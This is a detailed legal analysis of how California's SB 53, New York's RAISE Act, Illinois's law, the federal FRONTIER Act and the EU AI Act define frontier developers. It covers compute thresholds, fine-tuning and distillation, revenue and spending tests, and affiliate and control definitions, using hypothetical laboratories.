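| FRONTIER Act, July text | An entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model with enough computing | Unclear | No, but the model must be "made available or used" in interstate or foreign commerce |
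| EU AI Act | Whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name | No | Yes, though some internal use counts |

The Illinois row comes from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version Governor Pritzker signed in July 2026, so the final wording may differ slightly from the table. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the enacted definitions as closely tracking those of California and New York.

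### Training that stops early or that two companies share

Suppose Larkmoor cancels its training run after 9 × 10^25 operations and drops the reinforcement learning it had planned. It was a frontier developer in California and New York from the first day because it intended to use 1.2 × 10^26 operations. After the cancellation, it has not used enough computing to qualify and no longer intends to. The present tense of "intends" in the statutes suggests that its status ends when it cancels the run, although neither statute has a rule for abandoned runs.

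A company that planned only 9 × 10^25 operations would never have been a frontier developer, even if its model were identical to Larkmoor's. The evidence that distinguishes the two companies is in their budgets, chip reservations and emails. A developer could therefore delay coverage by leaving its reinforcement learning plans vague until the first run ends.

The state texts define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and most duties concern a developer's frontier models. For the first months of a training run, a company may be a frontier developer without yet having a frontier model, so a duty to report incidents involving "its frontier models" might not apply to anything. A court could avoid this by reading the term to include a model still in training.

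The FRONTIER Act does not mention intention. The U.S. House of Representatives text also requires a foundation model to be available or in use in commerce, so the abandoned model would probably never have brought Larkmoor under the bill.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate their total compute before the main run begins and notify the Commission then if the estimate exceeds 10^25. Larkmoor would have given notice before doing any of the training it later abandoned. Strictly, it would not yet have been a provider, because the Act's definition requires placing a model on the market.

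If Larkmoor and another laboratory jointly complete a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, each using 6 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model. In California, however, each company can argue that it used only half the computing itself, and SB 53 has no definition of "person" that would combine them. The New York State Assembly text defines "person" to include joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert". The two laboratories could therefore be one frontier developer in New York, though the statute does not specify which of them must publish the documents. Illinois's engrossed text defines "person" in much the same way.

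The FRONTIER Act applies to an "entity", a term it leaves undefined. But it also lacks the words about what each person has used, so either laboratory could count as having trained the whole model. California's reference to the person's own computing makes coverage clearer at the start of a run and weaker when companies share one. (Sister companies that divide the work raise a separate question about common control.)

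The European Commission usually treats the coordinator of a consortium as the provider, but sometimes the consortium itself, and decides case by case.

### Models made for a client, sold or kept in-house

If a bank pays Larkmoor to train a model to its specification, Larkmoor is a frontier developer under every American text because it does the training. The bank might be one too, since ordering and paying for a run could count as initiating it. I would be cautious about that reading, because "initiated" more naturally means that someone has started a run and not yet finished it.

 

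In Europe, by contrast, a client that has a model developed for it and places it on the market under its own name is the provider, and the contractor is not. The duties therefore fall on the company that decides who may use the model, rather than on the company that knows how it was trained, as in the American approach. In California, delivering the finished weights to the bank would probably also count as deployment, because Larkmoor would be making the model available to a third party for use. Larkmoor would then have to publish a transparency report about a model that the bank may have wanted to keep private.

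A buyer of finished weights has neither trained a model nor initiated its training, so it is not a frontier developer under any of the American texts. The seller is still a frontier developer in California and New York because it "has trained" the model, even if it no longer has a copy. If the seller closes down, nobody has a frontier developer's duties for that model.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), made a buyer the large developer of a model if it acquired full intellectual property rights and the seller kept none. The current act has no such rule. It requires a large frontier developer to renew its disclosure statement with the state when ownership of a model changes, but that requirement doesn't cover a buyer that has never trained a frontier model, because such a buyer isn't a large frontier developer.

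Under the Commission's guidelines, a seller that supplies a model to a buyer in the EU has placed it on the market and is its provider. If the sale takes place outside the EU and the buyer builds the model into a product for the EU market, the seller is still the provider unless it has clearly excluded use in the EU, in which case the buyer becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

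A company that trains a model and never releases it is a frontier developer in the three states. The FRONTIER Act would probably cover the company too if it used the model internally, since American courts read "interstate commerce" broadly. The EU definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. This would cover an insurer that used an unreleased model to decide European claims, but not a laboratory that only ran experiments on one. A software company whose unreleased model writes most of its product's code is harder to classify, because the company would have to decide whether that use is "essential".

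### Fine-tuning someone else's model

The EU AI Act does not specify when a company that modifies another's model becomes a provider. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats the company as a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, it asks whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

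The Commission chose a ratio because the compute needed to train on a given amount of data grows with the size of the model. A fixed compute threshold would treat the same modification differently on a large model and a small one. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the test applies only to downstream companies. When the original provider trains its own model further, the result still counts as the same model, however much compute the provider uses.

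The table applies the European test and the American count to five modifications of open-weight models by companies unconnected with the original developer.

| Original compute | Modification | Ratio | EU: is the modifier a provider? | US: combined total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 25% | No | 7.5 × 10^25, below the threshold |
| 6 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 42% | Yes | 8.5 × 10^25, below the threshold |
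| 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 22% | No | 1.1 × 10^26, above it |
| 9 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | 100% | Yes | 1.8 × 10^26, above it |
| 3 × 10^26 | 10^24 | 0.3% | No | 3.01 × 10^26, above it |

A modifier that becomes a provider normally has duties only for its own changes. It must document them, summarise the new training data and have a copyright policy for that data. But if the original model is classified as posing systemic risk, the modified model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities. All five originals in the table exceed 10^25, so the modifiers in the second and fourth rows would have to notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

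If a modifier does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^24 operations to modify a model trained with 6 × 10^25. If the company knows the original figure, its change is about 8% of the original and it is not a provider. If it cannot find out or estimate the figure, it exceeds the substitute threshold and is a provider. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore increase the legal burden on companies that build on its model.

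The guidelines leave some gaps. Three companies could modify a model in turn, each adding 30% of the compute used up to that point, and none would meet the test, although the final model would have used more than twice the original compute. It may also be unclear who modified a model when a company fine-tunes it through the original developer's online service. The Commission regards control of the weights as an important factor.

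The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine these providers since August 2026. It expected few modifiers to meet the test at first and left room to change its approach. The Commission's *General FAQ* still gave the one-third figure in April 2026, and no later revision appears to have been published.

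### Whether a modifier inherits the original compute

The American texts count modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", but they do not specify whether the developer must have trained the preceding model itself. If it need not have, the modified models in the last three rows of the table are all frontier models.

Someone who modifies a model is not automatically a frontier developer, because coverage in California and New York also depends on the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". A company that uses 10^24 operations to modify a model trained with 3 × 10^26 has not used the original developer's computing power in any ordinary sense. This seems the best answer to the worry, raised in Lawfare, that Airbnb could become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Qwen. It also fits SB 53's stated aim of covering developers "who are themselves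 at the frontier".

The counterargument is that the developer test refers back to the "technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model, which include the rule that adds the compute from the original training run. That compute might therefore count toward the total of whoever modifies the model. A November 2026 guide in the National Law Review treats buying an AI application as safe but advises that fine-tuning and material modifications "require closer assessment".

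The view that a fine-tuner inherits the original model's training compute is more plausible under the FRONTIER Act and the engrossed Illinois text, because neither has a separate test for how much compute the person has used. Read literally, they could cover a small company that fine-tuned a very large open model over a weekend. A court would probably try to avoid that result.

But the narrower reading has a serious gap, shown in the fourth row of the table. The original developer and the modifier each used 9 × 10^25 operations, for a total of 1.8 × 10^26. That total makes the model a frontier model, but neither company used enough to be a frontier developer in California or New York. The European ratio works better here because it covers the company that doubled the compute and leaves out the one that made a tiny change.

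### Distillation and New York's lost clause

A company that distils a stronger model into a cheaper one usually uses fewer than 10^26 operations. To cover such cases, New York's 2025 bill added a second kind of frontier model, one made by applying "knowledge distillation" to a model that met the main test. The new model had to be smaller than the original, have similar or equivalent capabilities, and cost more than $5 million in computing.

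The clause mainly bound companies that were already large, because the bill's duties applied only to a "large developer", which must have spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It would have dealt with those companies' "incognito" teachers. But a start-up that spent $6 million distilling a rival's frontier model would have had no duties, even though its student would have been a frontier model.

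The distillation clause was in force for eight days at most. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Hochul signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and the negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026. The original was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after it became law. The amendment replaced the whole article with one that does not mention distillation.

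European law treats distillation by a model's own developer differently from distillation by an outsider. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, and it counts a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model. A student that a company distils from its own teacher may therefore share the teacher's legal status, whereas a student distilled by an outsider is more naturally a new model. Larkmoor's student of 6 × 10^24 operations would exceed 10^23, the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose language model. Larkmoor would therefore have a provider's basic duties if it released the student in Europe, even if the Commission never designated the student.

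### Universities and non-commercial projects

New York's act exempts accredited colleges and universities "in New York State", to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. The 2025 version had no geographical limit, so universities outside the state have lost the exemption. The current act also exempts Empire AI, a research consortium in the state. Because of the words "to the extent", a university that trained a model for research and then sold access to it would probably lose the exemption for the sales. A company that trained the model jointly with the university would not share the exemption.

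Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that SB 53 has no academic exemption, and the engrossed Illinois text has none either. At the prices assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs between $70 million and $210 million, so the omission matters mostly for large consortia. None of the three states exempts a developer just for giving its model away. However, the definitions of "person" in New York and Illinois end with "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that they do not cover a government laboratory.

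The EU AI Act has no general exemption for universities, but a developer places a model on the market only if it supplies the model "in the course of a commercial activity". A company that gives its model away can still meet this test, while a university that publishes a model purely for research may well fall outside the Act. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act's exemption for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be broader.

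### How far the laws reach

RAISE applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". SB 53 has no equivalent clause, so any limit on its reach has to come from general rules about a state's power over conduct elsewhere. The engrossed Illinois text has wording similar to New York's, but only in its section on registration. The FRONTIER Act covers entities operating in interstate or foreign commerce, which would include a foreign laboratory that sells access to American customers.

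European law applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider based outside the EU must generally appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market.

Suppose a Singapore laboratory trains a frontier model in Malaysia and publishes the weights under a licence that forbids use in Europe and New York. If a German company ignores the licence and builds the model into a product, the Commission would treat that company as the provider, as long as the exclusion was clear. If a company in Albany does the same, the model is "operating" in New York, and New York's act has no provision that lets the laboratory rely on its licence. Read literally, the act could therefore apply to the laboratory because another company broke the licence.

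## Revenue and spending tests

A compute threshold covers every developer of a large model, regardless of the developer's wealth. Legislators usually add a size test so that the expensive duties apply only to wealthy developers. The standard reason is that not every AI developer should face the same regulation and start-ups should have room to work, as Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a press release from Representative Obernolte's office.

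In California, a frontier developer below the revenue threshold has fairly light duties. When it releases a frontier model, it must publish a short report with contact details, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. It must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Only a large frontier developer, one above the threshold, must write and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and tell the state about risks from using its models internally.

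SB 53 originally set its revenue threshold at $100 million a year. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists the increase to $500 million among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The $500 million figure therefore looks more like a political compromise than an estimate of the revenue level at which danger begins.

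Had SB 53 applied in 2025, the higher final threshold could have spared Anthropic the heavier duties. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts the company's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $87 million in January 2024 and $1 billion that December. If it grew at a constant rate in between, Anthropic earned roughly $370 million during 2024, which is above the original threshold but below the final one. Its run rate then reached $4 billion in July 2025 and more than $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Because the law looks at revenue from the previous calendar year, Anthropic could have grown about ninefold in a year without the heavier duties. By the time SB 53 took effect, the company was far above both thresholds.

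### What counts, and over what period

In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and pass either a revenue test or a spending test. An earlier Anthropic proposal set the revenue figure at about $100 million, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. The figure has since risen fivefold, as California's did. The last row of the table comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball that has no revenue test or compute threshold.

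| Instrument | Revenue | Spending | Must both be met? | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE | Above $500 million, from any source | No test | Only one test | Preceding calendar year |
| AI Kill Switch Act | At least $500 million, from the covered technology | No test of the company's spending | Only one test | Preceding calendar year |
| Anthropic's framework | Above $500 million, from AI, adjusted for inflation | Above $1 billion on AI research and development | No, either is enough | One year |
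| FRONTIER Act, large | Above $50 million, from any source | At least $1 billion on AI development | Yes | Preceding 36 months, checked monthly |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | Above $5 billion, from any source | At least $10 billion on AI development | Yes | Preceding 36 months, checked monthly |
| Ball's draft | No test | At least $1 billion on frontier AI research and development | Only one test | Preceding 36 months |

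The codified text of SB 53, reproduced by Counsel Stack, refers to "annual gross revenues" without limiting them to AI. A supermarket chain that trained a frontier model for its own use would therefore be a large frontier developer because of its grocery sales. Counting all revenue makes the test easy to apply, since the company already has that figure in its accounts.

The Kill Switch Act counts only revenue from the covered technology, which is closer to the activity the bill regulates but harder to measure. Suppose a software company with 10 million subscribers adds an AI assistant and raises its monthly price from $30 to $33. Its annual AI revenue is $360 million if only the increase counts, or nearly $4 billion if the whole subscription does. The bill has no rule for dividing the price, and its threshold lies between these two figures. Anthropic's phrase "AI-derived revenue" has the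 same weakness.

SB 53's definition of "gross revenues" does not settle whether they include the share of sales that a cloud platform keeps. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* reports that Anthropic is understood to record some sales through cloud platforms at the full price, while OpenAI records certain cloud sales net of the platform's share. If a smaller developer's customers paid $600 million through a cloud company that keeps a quarter, the developer's revenue would be $600 million under the first method and $450 million under the second. A court might decide that "gross revenues" requires the first method whatever the accounts show.

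The FRONTIER Act defines spending more carefully. The U.S. House of Representatives text counts amounts that a company pays or incurs for AI "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation", regardless of how the company accounts for them. Suppose a laboratory buys $1.2 billion of chips for training and writes off the cost evenly over five years. Its accounts show an expense of $240 million a year, or $720 million over three years. The federal bill would count the full $1.2 billion at once, so the laboratory would meet the spending condition. Ball instead counts expenditures recognised under standard American accounting rules, which might produce the lower figure.

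The federal definition also isn't limited to frontier models, so a carmaker's spending on self-driving software would count. It doesn't list the cost of running finished models for customers, so a company that uses the same chips for training and for serving customers would have to split the cost of those chips between the two uses.

Checking the total every month shortens the delay that a calendar-year test creates. A developer spending $30 million a month would pass $1 billion in its thirty-fourth month. If it also had enough revenue, it would become large on the first day of the next month. It would then have 90 days, or until a year after enactment if that came later, to publish a framework and hire an auditor. Companies can also stop being large under the same rule. If the laboratory that bought the chips spent little afterwards, the purchase would drop out of the total after three years,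 and the laboratory would no longer be large even if it still had the model.

### What "and" does

The table below applies four of the tests to hypothetical laboratories. Each laboratory has trained a frontier model, has no affiliates, and earns all its revenue from AI. Its annual revenue and spending have not changed over the last three years.

| Revenue and AI development spending per year | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework | Ball's draft |
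|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; $1 billion | Not large | Not large | Not covered, since spending must exceed $1 billion | Covered |
| None; $1.2 billion | Not large | Not large | Covered | Covered |
| $20 million; $400 million | Not large | Large | Not covered | Covered |
| $700 million; $200 million | Large | Not large | Covered | Not covered |
| $1.5 billion; $8 billion | Large | Large, but not very large | Covered | Covered |

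The first laboratory has spent $3 billion but is outside the FRONTIER Act's large tier because it has sold nothing. The fourth has sold $2.1 billion of AI services but is also outside the tier because it has spent too little on development. The last has spent $24 billion, more than twice the spending threshold for a very large developer, but its three-year revenue of $4.5 billion is just below the revenue threshold, so it would not need a licensed outside verifier.

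The revenue condition for the large tier is oddly low. It requires $50 million over three years, which averages less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of California's figure. Almost any laboratory that sells its models and can spend $1 billion on them will meet it, so in practice it mainly excludes laboratories that have chosen not to sell anything yet.

Safe Superintelligence is the best-known laboratory of that kind. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024, and the company has said its first product will be a safe superintelligence. It had reportedly raised about $3 billion by 2025. It publishes no accounts or training figures, so outsiders don't know how much of the money it has spent or whether it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

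The June discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have left Safe Superintelligence out of the heavier tier. That draft defined large developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill added a spending test, but its text requires "both" revenue and spending, so spending alone is not enough to cover Safe Superintelligence. The sponsors' descriptions can suggest otherwise. Franklin described coverage as tied to "substantial AI research and development investments", and Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the upper tiers as "keyed to AI-related development expenditures", though its summary also gives the revenue figures.

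The claim is partly right about the lowest tier. The July text dropped the revenue threshold that the June draft applied to all frontier developers. If Safe Superintelligence has trained a frontier model and uses it in commerce, it would be an ordinary frontier developer. It would have to report critical safety incidents, and the Secretary of Commerce could restrict its model in an emergency. But developers owe a transparency report only when they deploy a model, and only large developers must report catastrophic risks from internal use. An ordinary frontier developer that releases nothing would therefore avoid both duties, even though it uses its models only internally. California's law has the same gap.

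Interest income could change the federal result, because the bill does not define "gross revenues". If a laboratory keeps $1 billion in the bank at 4%, it earns $120 million over three years, which is more than the $50 million required. Accountants would normally call this investment income rather than revenue. But federal small-business size rules count interest as part of a company's receipts, so the argument for counting it as revenue here isn't absurd. Safe Superintelligence would then count as large if it had also spent $1 billion on development.

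New York's 2025 bill used a test based on spending on computing instead of revenue, which might have covered the company more simply. The 2026 amendment replaced that test with California's.

Changing "and" to "or" in the FRONTIER Act would fix this problem but create another, since any frontier developer with $50 million of revenue in three years would count as a large one. Deleting the revenue condition from the large tier and keeping the spending one would be better. A regulator could not make that change, because the bill only lets the Under Secretary raise the figures.

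### Which known developers pass

Few of the available figures have been audited, but the largest companies exceed the thresholds by so much that this hardly matters. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investor-data page that cites the company's share registration document, gives revenue of $11.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and $17.0 billion for the third. Quarterly figures in such documents are normally unaudited. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a commentary based on public reporting, gives $4.8 billion for the first quarter and states that none of its figures are audited. Anthropic clearly meets the revenue tests in SB 53 and in its own framework, and the revenue half of the test for a very large developer. The other half requires $10 billion of development spending. Revenue figures don't measure spending, but Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, so it has very probably spent that much.

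OpenAI's annualised revenue reached $25 billion in February 2026, according to an unaudited figure reported by The Information (2026). At that rate, about $2 billion a month, OpenAI would pass California's annual threshold in just over a week. Its development spending is very probably above $10 billion too.

Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, publish audited accounts showing hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue. They easily pass any test that counts all revenue, but the Kill Switch Act is harder to apply to them because most of their revenue comes from advertising. If a company gives a chatbot away to keep people on a social network, it is unclear how much of its advertising revenue comes "from such technology".

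DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, raised $7.4 billion in its first funding round, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026). Investment isn't revenue, so the funding does not make DeepSeek a large developer under California's law. But DeepSeek could afford to spend $1 billion on development, and spending that much would bring it under Ball's draft. The FRONTIER Act would also require $50 million of revenue and a frontier model. DeepSeek has no public accounts, so its status under these tests is unknown.

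The Kill Switch Act's revenue test can also cover companies that sell products built on other people's models. The Information's *Google Cloud and AWS Shine in Big Tech's Quarterly Update* lists a report that the coding company Cursor had passed a revenue pace of $2.7 billion by April 2026. If that pace continued, Cursor would exceed $500 million for the year and meet the test in 2027, as long as its sales count as revenue from a covered system.

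### Whether the law should cover companies instead of models

In the statutes, size only determines how heavy a developer's duties are. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that size should usually determine who is covered. Their sample clause would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Nobody would need to count training operations, and a company would know from its budget whether it was covered.

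The first of the argument's three main premises is that training compute is a poor guide to capability and is getting worse. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding, but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Training compute is also becoming harder to count. It is unclear whether repeated work should count twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, or whether every use of a model that keeps learning after release is also training.

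The second premise is that many dangers come from the company as a whole rather than from one model. A spy might steal an algorithm that lets a rival build a powerful model. Or a developer might have one model that is good at acting independently but can provide no information about pathogens, and a weaker one that can provide a great deal. Together, they could be more dangerous than either alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drugs don't usually change in this way after they leave the factory, so regulating them one product at a time makes more sense.

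The third premise is that only a few companies work at the frontier, including five to ten in the United States, and that this group changes more slowly than the models do. Legislators can therefore keep a spending threshold up to date more easily than a technical one.

The second premise seems the strongest, but it is a better argument for company-wide duties than for a spending trigger. A law could use a compute threshold to find the companies and then regulate everything they do. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this hybrid could be a sensible intermediate step, and SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act already resemble it. The case for a spending trigger depends more on the third premise, that the dangerous work will stay inside a few rich companies.

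Ball's own earlier figures cast doubt on that. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) predicts that any expensive AI capability will cost about a tenth as much within roughly 12 months. At that rate, a capability that costs $1 billion to develop this year would cost $100 million next year and $10 million the year after. A company that copied it would stay far below the spending threshold. Caputo (2025) argues that regulators could concentrate on large companies because pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, was expensive and easy to track at scale, and that there is growing evidence this period is ending.

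Specialised models can cost even less. On the assumptions used earlier, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens of DNA would take about 90,000 chip-hours, or roughly $180,000 at $2 an hour, which is less than a five-thousandth of the spending threshold. The sample clause covers only research aimed at general abilities, so it would exclude this work anyway.

An entity-based law can regulate a large company's decision to publish the weights of a dangerous model. But as Ball notes, someone with the weights can often remove the model's safeguards with very little computing power. The people who do this will not have spent $1 billion, and the original developer cannot monitor or switch off copies on their machines.

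Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate much of this. They concede that entity-based regulation may not be adequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier, though they do support making critical infrastructure more resilient. They also reply that the newest risks will still tend to appear first at the largest companies, which therefore need regulation of their own. That is a convincing reason to cover large companies, but it doesn't justify leaving out smaller ones whose models are just as dangerous.

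A size test is better suited to deciding how much paperwork a company can afford than whether it should have to protect its model weights. An annual audit is a much heavier expense for a company with $20 million of revenue than for one with $20 billion, but a stolen dangerous model can do the same harm whatever its developer earned last year. Yet the FRONTIER Act requires developers to describe their weight security only as part of the safety framework, which only large developers have to write. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion and sold nothing would have to report a theft of its weights, but the bill would not require it to explain beforehand how it was protecting them.

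## Commonly controlled groups

A company can put its AI research in one subsidiary and its sales in another. Suppose the subsidiary that trains a frontier model has no revenue, its parent has revenue of $400 million a year, and a sister company under the same parent makes $200 million a year selling access to the model. None of the three exceeds the $500 million threshold that makes a frontier developer "large" in California, New York and Illinois, but their combined revenue is $600 million. If the law counted only the revenue of the company that trained the model, the group could avoid the heavier duties by dividing its business this way.

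Legislators prevent this by counting the money of a commonly controlled group, meaning all the companies under one controller. The state laws add an affiliate's whole revenue, not a share proportional to ownership. A parent that owns 60% of the laboratory and has revenue of $400 million adds $400 million, while an investor with 10% and no control adds nothing. The total therefore depends on whether one company controls another, and most of the texts don't define control.

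The state laws also don't explain how to treat payments within a group. If the sister company sells $300 million of AI services and pays the laboratory $250 million for the model, their separate accounts show a total of $550 million in revenue. Consolidated accounts, which cancel internal sales, show $300 million. The laws refer to what the companies "collectively" earned, which fits the consolidated figure better, since only $300 million came from customers. The FRONTIER Act has the same problem with spending. If a parent pays its laboratory $600 million to train a model and the laboratory spends that sum on chips and staff, adding the two amounts gives $1.2 billion, which exceeds the bill's $1 billion threshold, although only $600 million has left the group.

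### Six definitions of an affiliate

| Instrument | Who can be an affiliate | Direct and indirect links | Definition of "control" | What the group adds up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | A "person" controlling, controlled by, or under common control with another | "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries" | None | All gross revenue |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An "entity" with one of the same three links | Not mentioned | None | Revenue from the covered technology |
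| FRONTIER Act, July text | An "entity" with one of the same three links | Only "through an intermediary" | None | All gross revenue, and AI development spending |
| Ball's draft | An "entity" with one of the same three links | "directly or indirectly" | 25% of votes, the right to appoint most of the board, or a controlling influence | AI research and development spending |

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, and the law the Illinois General Assembly enacted use the same wording as the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). That wording closely follows a federal securities rule, except for the position of a comma. The federal rule has "directly, or indirectly through one or more intermediaries", so only indirect control needs an intermediary. The state laws put the comma after "indirectly", so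 a lawyer could argue that direct control needs one too, but that reading would make the word "directly" meaningless. A court would almost certainly read the state laws to cover a subsidiary that the parent owns directly.

New York and Illinois define "person" to include individuals. A founder who controls two companies is therefore an affiliate of both, and the companies are affiliates of each other. The federal bills use the word "entity," which may not cover an individual, but two companies with the same owner are still under common control.

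The Kill Switch Act leaves out "directly or indirectly". The omission is probably harmless, since a company that controls a parent would ordinarily control the parent's subsidiary too. More importantly, the U.S. House text adds up only revenue "from such technology", so the marine insurer's premiums wouldn't count towards Larkmoor's size.

Ball's draft has the most complete definition of an affiliate, but the clause that uses it is ambiguous. A developer's spending is "aggregated with affiliates under common control", which plainly includes sister companies. But the definition lists controlling a developer separately from being under common control with it, so a literal reader could leave out a parent company's spending. Ball presumably meant to include the whole group.

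### Whether the FRONTIER Act misses a directly owned subsidiary

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines an affiliate as an entity that "controls another entity through an intermediary", or that has one of the other two links "through such intermediary". A parent that holds the laboratory's shares directly has no intermediary, so the definition, read literally, excludes the parent, and its money does not count.

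A laboratory might have spent $600 million on AI development in three years, while its parent, which has plenty of revenue, has spent another $500 million. If the parent owns the laboratory directly, the total is $600 million and the laboratory is not large, but putting an empty holding company between them raises the total to $1.1 billion and makes the laboratory large. A group with such a holding company could therefore escape the rule by removing it.

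The result for sister companies is less clear. If their shared parent is the intermediary that connects them, a sister's spending would count even though the parent's would not. But the parent could also be seen as the controller, with no intermediary between it and either company, in which case the sister's spending would not count.

A court would have good reason to reject the literal reading. Nobody has suggested a purpose for excluding the simplest kind of group, and the exclusion would make the words "together with its affiliates" nearly useless against evasion. But courts also tend to apply statutory definitions as written. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court applied a statute's definition of "whistleblower" even though it excluded people most readers would call whistleblowers. A developer could cite that case to make a non-frivolous argument for the literal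 reading, though it might well lose.

Adding the phrase "directly, or indirectly through one or more intermediaries" would fix the definition of "affiliate". The accounts of the November revision don't mention any change to this definition. The Under Secretary of Commerce could not easily fix it after enactment, because the bill's rulemaking section covers frameworks, verifiers, modifications, procedures and thresholds, but not the meaning of "affiliate".

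### What "control" means in other laws

American law has several existing but conflicting definitions of control. The last column applies each definition to an investor that holds 30% of a laboratory's votes and names two of its seven directors.

| Field | Test | Does the 30% investor control the laboratory? |
|---|---|---|
| Securities (SEC Rule 405) | Power to direct management and policies, through votes, contract or otherwise; no percentage | Depends on the facts |
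| Banking (Bank Holding Company Act) | 25% of a class of voting shares, control over the election of most directors, or a controlling influence | Yes |
| Mergers (premerger notification rules) | 50% of votes, or a contractual power to name half the directors | No |
| Tax (parent and subsidiary groups) | At least 80% of votes or value; more than 50% for some tests of gross receipts | No |
| Insurance in New York | Presumed at 10% of votes, but open to rebuttal | Presumably |

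If the investor earned $2 billion last year, the laboratory would be a large frontier developer under the banking test but not under the merger test. It would therefore have to write a safety framework in California only if the banking test applied.

A California court would probably choose the securities test, because SB 53 borrows the securities wording and the state's Corporations Code generally defines control as the power to direct management and policies. That test fits the purpose fairly well, because an investor that can stop a model's release can affect how the developer behaves, whatever percentage it owns. But the test is hard to apply in advance, and under California's own criteria, a definition is better if people can apply it early and simply.

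New York has an easier way to define "control." The New York State Senate text lets the office that administers RAISE adopt rules to implement the act, and defining the term seems a natural use of that power. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers and already uses percentage tests. If it applied the insurance presumption of control to RAISE, a shareholder with 10% of the vote would have to show that it did not control the laboratory.

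Ball's test is essentially the one used in banking. A developer can look up whether an investor meets the 25% threshold, and the "controlling influence" criterion covers an investor that holds 24.9% but runs the company. A statute could improve on the test slightly by treating 25% as a rebuttable presumption of control. At present, a fund with 26% of the votes would be an affiliate even if it took no part in running the developer.

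### Adding up money, adding up computing and sharing the duty

A law can combine the revenue of commonly controlled companies, combine the compute they used to train a model, or make the whole group responsible for compliance. The state laws expressly do only the first, and combining revenue does not imply either of the others.

Suppose a corporate group that earns $3 billion a year splits 1.2 × 10^26 operations of training between two sister companies. Sister A uses 7 × 10^25 on the original training run and passes the weights to Sister B, which uses 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. This is technically possible. As Pistillo and Villalobos note, pre-training and fine-tuning rely on the same basic operations and differ in their amount, data and effects, so the group can conveniently transfer the model between the two stages.

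| Instrument | Does the finished model pass the model test? | Is either sister a developer with duties? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably | Arguably neither, since each used less than 10^26 itself |
| RAISE | Probably | Probably the two together, as persons "acting in concert" |
| SB 315 | Probably | Probably the two together, on the same wording |
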